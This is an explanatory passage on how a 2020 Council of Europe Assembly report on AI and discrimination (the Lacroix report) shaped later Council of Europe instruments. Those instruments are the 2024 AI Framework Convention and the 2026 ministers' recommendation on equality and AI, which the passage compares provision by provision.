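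Omitting an open list of protected grounds is more serious. In the resolution, the Assembly named many grounds on which AI may discriminate, from sex to health status, but did not ask states to protect all of them or to let courts add others. The EU's anti-discrimination directives have a closed list, which Xenidis gives as sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. Poverty is not on it, so if fraud software gives poor people worse scores, a claimant relying on the directives has to show a link between poverty and a listed ground. Under an open list, like the one in the European Convention, a court could consider discrimination against the poor directly. The example is realistic, since Belgium discontinued a welfare profiling system called OASIS in 2023 after researchers exposed a risk of this kind of discrimination.

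An open list of protected grounds makes testing harder, because a developer cannot test for a characteristic that no court has yet recognised. States could deal with this by requiring tests for a fixed set of grounds while allowing people to sue over others. Lacroix had written that the list "should be open", but he did not explain why he left this point out of the draft resolution.

Lacroix was more tentative about two other ideas. One was that public authorities could build their own algorithms as an alternative to those of the big technology companies, whose logic is purely commercial. This might make sense for news feeds, since a public service would not need to maximise advertising revenue. It is less promising for welfare, because SyRI and Robodebt were already government projects. Lacroix gave no example and no estimate of the cost.

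Lacroix's other idea was to examine whether AI creates a need for new human rights. He suggested rights to human autonomy, to transparency and justification, to "overview of AI" and to moral integrity. Under a right to justification, the refused claimant could have obtained the reasons for her score. The others are harder to assess because he did not define them, and it is unclear what a right to autonomy would add to the right to private life. The resolution also omits his proposal to involve citizens and civil society from the outset, and recommends only that development teams be diverse and interdisciplinary.

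### The request to the ministers and their answer

In Lacroix's recommendation, the Assembly asked only that the Committee of Ministers take into account the "particularly serious potential impact" of AI on equality and non-discrimination when it assessed whether an international legal framework was necessary and feasible. Unlike Bergamini's call for a binding instrument, this only required the ministers to consider the issue, which they could do without changing their plans.

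The ministers forwarded the recommendation to CAHAI and to two of the organisation's permanent expert committees for information and possible comments. The anti-discrimination committee (CDADI) replied in its *Observations of the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion*, dated 8 January 2021. It welcomed the recommendation, stressed the role of equality bodies and undertook to keep raising discrimination in CAHAI's assessment. It would also "consider possible future work of its own". However, it named as a basis for work in this field a 2018 Council of Europe study by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, which Lacroix had also cited. If a later Council of Europe text resembles Lacroix's report, both may have drawn on that study.

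By the summer, CDADI had a more definite plan. Its programme for 2022 and 2023 included a "sectoral instrument", a text devoted solely to AI, non-discrimination and equality, according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2183(2020)* (2021). The human rights committee (CDDH), which met from 15 to 18 June, supported this work. It also thought a handbook on human rights and AI would be highly appropriate, but proposed postponing its own to 2022–2025 to avoid duplicating other committees' work.

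The planned instrument went well beyond Lacroix's request to the ministers and was an early sign of the recommendation on equality and AI that they adopted in 2026. His report may have encouraged CDADI to propose it. Another likely cause is the ministers' meeting in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, where they asked their deputies to focus on a possible framework with a binding instrument of general principles and additional instruments, binding or not, for specific sectors. A text on AI and equality fits that design, and the CDDH did not attribute the plan to Lacroix.

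The Committee of Ministers adopted its reply to Lacroix's recommendation on 22 September 2021, eleven months after the Assembly's vote. It shared the Assembly's concerns and reaffirmed that the European Convention and the European Social Charter already require states to respect equality. It added that AI can help combat discrimination when people use it "to detect and mitigate human bias". In January, CDADI had made a similar point about racism.

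This was a fair addition, since the resolution does not mention such uses. The ministers gave no example, but a welfare office could analyse its past decisions to see whether caseworkers refuse similar claims more often when the applicant has a foreign name. Such an analysis would face some of the problems Lacroix described, such as missing data on ethnic origin.

Most of the rest of the reply describes the Hamburg decision, under which negotiations on the general instrument were to begin by May 2022. The ministers had made this commitment four months earlier and had already quoted it in July, in their reply to Bergamini's recommendation. They did not credit the Assembly with it in either reply.

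The ministers answered the request itself with a promise to "bear in mind" the impact on equality in future work. CAHAI had agreed its feasibility study in December 2020, so much of the assessment that the Assembly wanted to influence was already complete. The ministers noted that the study contained numerous references to equality and non-discrimination, which were probably enough to satisfy such a modest request. Their promise had little force for the coming negotiations, because it did not commit them to a separate article on discrimination, a shared burden of proof or a public register, and they could have kept it by discussing the subject and then deciding to do nothing.

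The Committee of Ministers did not respond to the detailed proposals in the resolution, which the Assembly had addressed to others. It was up to each government and parliament to act on them, and the Assembly had set no deadline and had not asked anyone to report back.

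## Later Council of Europe rules on AI and discrimination, and the report's part in them, 2021 to 2026

In Hamburg in 2021, the ministers planned a general AI treaty with additional texts for particular sectors. They have since adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention of May 2024, which is binding on states that ratify it but has only one short article on equality. They also adopted a non-binding Committee of Ministers recommendation in March 2026, with 39 paragraphs on equality and AI. The treaty's drafters listed Lacroix's two texts among the many they had taken into account. The ministers did not mention any Assembly text in their recommendation, although one paragraph closely follows the wording of his resolution.

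### From the feasibility study to the treaty

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study at an online meeting from 15 to 17 December 2020, less than two months after the Assembly's vote. More than 200 people took part in the meeting, and the Assembly's president, Rik Daems, was among those who opened it, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. CAHAI concluded that existing rules did not provide enough legal certainty and proposed a mix of binding and non-binding instruments, according to a law firm's summary, *The Council of Europe publishes feasibility study on developing a legal instrument* (Inside Privacy).

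In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based programs and automated decision-making in general. It wanted to avoid a definition so technical that it would soon be outdated, or so vague that states would apply it differently. Lacroix had given much the same reasons in his memorandum, and both approaches would have covered Robodebt.

The treaty's drafters took a narrower definition from the OECD. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary on the treaty that this definition distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule, so the treaty would probably not cover it, even though it did more damage than any other scheme in Lacroix's report.

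A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty with eleven observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. Because the participants' legal systems differed so much, the drafters left each state a good deal of choice about how to comply.

Article 10, on equality and non-discrimination, requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination under the law that already applies to that party. Each party must also adopt or maintain measures to overcome inequalities and achieve fair outcomes, in line with its existing obligations.

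The words "or maintain" allow a state to comply with Article 10 through laws it already has. The Council of Europe's commentary confirms this, giving general non-discrimination law as an example, and adds that no provision is intended to create new human rights. Article 10 therefore does not require a country without a shared burden of proof to introduce one. Article 16, on risk, is closer to what Lacroix demanded. Under it, parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate", and again after significant changes.

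Article 3 applies the treaty fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. This is presumably why Lacroix called the draft lax in April 2024. The choice leaves the treaty weakest on cases like Facebook's housing and job advertisements, where he had his strongest evidence of discrimination. The compulsory part covers SyRI and the Polish system for sorting unemployed people, but he had no figures showing that either discriminated.

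The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). The memorandum is part of a June 2025 proposal that the EU conclude the treaty, which is its equivalent of ratifying it. Signing alone does not make the treaty binding, and it enters into force about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Ratification was still a concern in May 2026, when Tuula Haatainen, a Finnish socialist on Lacroix's old committee, asked member states to sign, ratify and implement the treaty. Her report, *Enhancing co-operation between parliaments and equality bodies* (2026), led to the Assembly's Resolution 2658.

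### The ministers' recommendation on equality and AI

The recommendation on equality took longer. CDADI, the anti-discrimination committee, had planned it in 2021, and in 2023 adopted a study by Ivana Bartoletti and Raphaële Xenidis of how AI can promote equality and also discriminate. A specialist committee then drafted the recommendation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the EU's position. CDADI and the Gender Equality Commission, another Council of Europe committee, considered the draft together in November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 4 March 2026.

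All 27 EU countries are among the Council of Europe's 46 member states, though the EU itself is not a member. They agreed a common position in advance through the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). Bulgaria and Hungary each added a statement, which the Council of the EU circulated on 11 November 2025. Bulgaria rejected the draft's gender terminology as contrary to its constitution. The adopted text still lists gender, gender identity and expression, and sex characteristics among the possible grounds of discrimination, as Lacroix's resolution had done. The dispute was about whom the law should protect, and Bulgaria could still act on the parts about audits and evidence.

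The table compares the Assembly's resolution with the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Subject | Assembly's resolution, 2020 | Ministers' recommendation, 2026 | Stronger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registers | Parliaments should require authorities to record their use of AI systematically | States should contribute to, maintain or "consider" creating registers of systems with a significant impact on human rights | 2020 on the duty to register; 2026 on what an entry can contain |
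| Parliamentary oversight | Regular debates, and notice to parliament before deployment | Oversight, with regular debates "where appropriate"; no advance notice | 2020 |
| Burden of proof | Victims should not face a "disproportionate" burden | States should apply existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift of the burden | 2026 |
| Equality bodies | Full powers and the necessary resources | Resources, independence and a role in court; states should consider a right to information and to test systems | 2026 |
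| Impact assessment | Organisations should "consider building capacity" for it | Assessments before deployment and throughout a system's life; standards for discrimination audits | 2026 |
| Workforce diversity | More women, girls and minorities in scientific education and careers | Diversity at all levels of organisations that provide or use AI, and action against discrimination at work | 2020 on education; 2026 on workplaces |
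| Proxies | Names proxies as a cause of discriminatory results | Recognises discrimination by proxy and defines it | 2026 |

The recommendation offers more to someone who already suspects discrimination. One example is the claimant with foreign-born parents whom a welfare office refused because of a high fraud score. If her country followed the recommendation closely, the office would have to explain the software's part in the decision and keep a record of what it had done to prevent bias. An equality body could also go to court in its own name.

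The ministers' wording on proof could help her most. They suggest shifting the burden of proof particularly when someone alleges that an organisation took no measures against bias, or when the organisation fails to disclose information it was obliged to provide. She might then be able to start with the office's lack of precautions, before she had figures on how it treated other people. But an office could probably defeat that argument by producing a record of a superficial test. States may also apply their existing rules of evidence, so a government that changes nothing can say it has complied.

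The ministers add a right to test systems, which Lacroix had left out, but they ask states only to "consider" it. An equality body with access to the welfare office's software could test it with artificial profiles, a method Iyigüngör had described at the hearing of Lacroix's committee.

The ministers also ask governments only to consider creating registers, so a government can decide against one. Their version has two advantages. It is not confined to public authorities, so a register could include a bank's credit-scoring system, and an entry can summarise the impact assessment, which would give the claimant more information than a name and a purpose. But it covers only systems with a "significant impact" on human rights, and officials may leave out a system they wrongly think is harmless.

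The ministers also left out the duty to notify parliament in advance. Notice might not prevent another Robodebt, but without it members may learn of a system only when constituents start to complain. A recommendation to governments was an obvious place for this duty, since governments would give the notice.

The ministers went further than the resolution on two other points. Their list of protected characteristics is open, as Lacroix had wanted in his memorandum, because it begins with "such as". It includes property and social origin, which are relevant to discrimination against poor people. The ministers also encourage states to review their rules on collecting equality data, meaning figures on how different groups fare. They did not repeat the Assembly's confusing references to the presumption of innocence. They also did not mention discrimination by association, although they cover "perceived"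 characteristics, which should protect someone whom an advertiser wrongly takes for a Muslim.

The ministers asked governments to review progress regularly and report on it, which the Assembly had not asked for. They exempted AI activities that directly concern national security. They also noted that a system can comply with all the laws on AI and still discriminate. This matters in the EU, where a company might otherwise cite its compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as proof that its system is fair.

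### Practical guidance and the Assembly's later texts

On 17 September 2026 the Council of Europe presented a method for investigating suspected discrimination involving AI, written by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. According to the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), equality bodies using the method identify the systems involved, gather information, assess it legally and technically, and then look for a remedy. Belgium's Unia worked on the two-year project with equality bodies from Finland and Portugal, and the EU paid part of the cost.

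Lacroix's report lacked this kind of practical help, though investigators will still need the legal power to obtain information. In Belgium, the right to information and testing that the ministers suggested in March could make the method much more useful to Unia.

The Assembly's equality committee has meanwhile returned to AI. In May 2024 Lacroix and 21 other members called for tools and indicators to measure AI's effect on gender equality in a motion, PACE's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* (2024). Edite Estrela, a Portuguese socialist, became rapporteur. The committee heard Hooper in December 2025, and in March 2026 two Council of Europe officials presented the ministers' new recommendation to it, according to PACE's *Synopsis of the meetings held in Paris on 20 March 2026* (2026). They also presented a recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women and a handbook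 on human rights and AI, the subject that the human rights committee had postponed in 2021.

The committee has since called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from biased systems and from violence that uses technology. According to PACE's announcement, the committee warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The committee probably adopted the text in Paris on 30 November 2026, at the last meeting listed in PACE's *Work programme (2026)* (2026) and less than four weeks before Estrela's deadline. The programme also includes a planned report on AI and older people. Lacroix covered all groups in one report, but his successors are covering some of them separately.

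Haatainen's report of May 2026 contains a better Dutch example than SyRI. She describes how algorithms the tax authorities used to detect childcare benefit fraud systematically discriminated against people with a foreign or migrant background, and how the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The case involves both unequal treatment and serious harm, while few of the examples in Lacroix's report involve both.

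### Evidence of Lacroix's influence

The best official evidence of the report's part in the treaty is a footnote in the treaty's commentary. The Council of Europe lists seven sets of earlier texts that the negotiators took into account, from the OECD's principles to the EU's AI Act. One set consists of the Assembly's texts of October 2020, and the footnote names Resolution 2343 and Recommendation 2183 among them. The footnote shows that Lacroix's work was part of the background to the negotiations, but it does not link his texts to Article 10 or any other provision, and it gives equal credit to the texts from the other six Assembly reports.

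CAHAI's feasibility study had cited Lacroix's report in a similar way, along with the other six, to support a general statement that AI is transforming people's lives. On proxy discrimination, which is much closer to his subject, it instead cited Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study for the Council of Europe and a 2020 article by Sandra Wachter. Lacroix had also used both scholars' work.

Some of the praise for Lacroix's work is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. He was one of the signatories of the 2024 motion on gender equality, which credits his report with having "paved the way for a reflection" on non-discrimination and transparent algorithms. Zoltan Taubner, the secretary to the Committee of Ministers, thanked the whole Assembly for its "initiatives and constructive role" on the treaty in a letter that PACE published in 2024, but it was Bergamini's resolution that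 had called for a binding instrument.

The 2026 recommendation contains stronger evidence, though only in one paragraph. In 2020 the Assembly wanted public authorities' use of AI to be "subject to adequate parliamentary oversight and public scrutiny", and asked for regular parliamentary debates. Paragraph 29 of the recommendation uses the same eight words about public authorities and also mentions regular debates in parliament. So close a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters most probably took the phrase from the resolution or from a later document that had borrowed it, although both texts may have drawn on an older one. If they took it from Lacroix, they kept his general aim but left out the duty to notify parliament, which would have been easier to enforce.

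The other similarities are weak evidence of the report's influence. Both texts cover digital literacy, research into bias, diversity at work and money for equality bodies, but many organisations were recommending these things. In the resolution, the Assembly endorsed the ministers' recommendation of April 2020 on algorithmic systems and proposals by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. Both had already called for human rights impact assessments, so the 2026 drafters could have taken that idea from elsewhere. CDADI's list of related documents, in the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, includes the 2018 and 2023 studies but no Assembly text.

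The EU's AI Act is another likely source. It requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems and to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Most of the governments that adopted the recommendation had already agreed to these rules as EU members, and they had coordinated their position on the draft. The Act could therefore explain the passages on registers and impact assessments without any influence from the Assembly. The resolution is a better explanation for the paragraph on parliamentary debates.

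Lacroix could also have had an effect through national parliaments, to which he addressed his most specific requests. His own country, Belgium, still had no comprehensive public register in 2025. A register elsewhere would not prove his influence, because Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in September 2020, before the Assembly voted. Haatainen sent national parliaments a questionnaire for her report, but the topics she lists concern their cooperation with equality bodies, not whether governments notify parliaments of new AI systems or keep a register.
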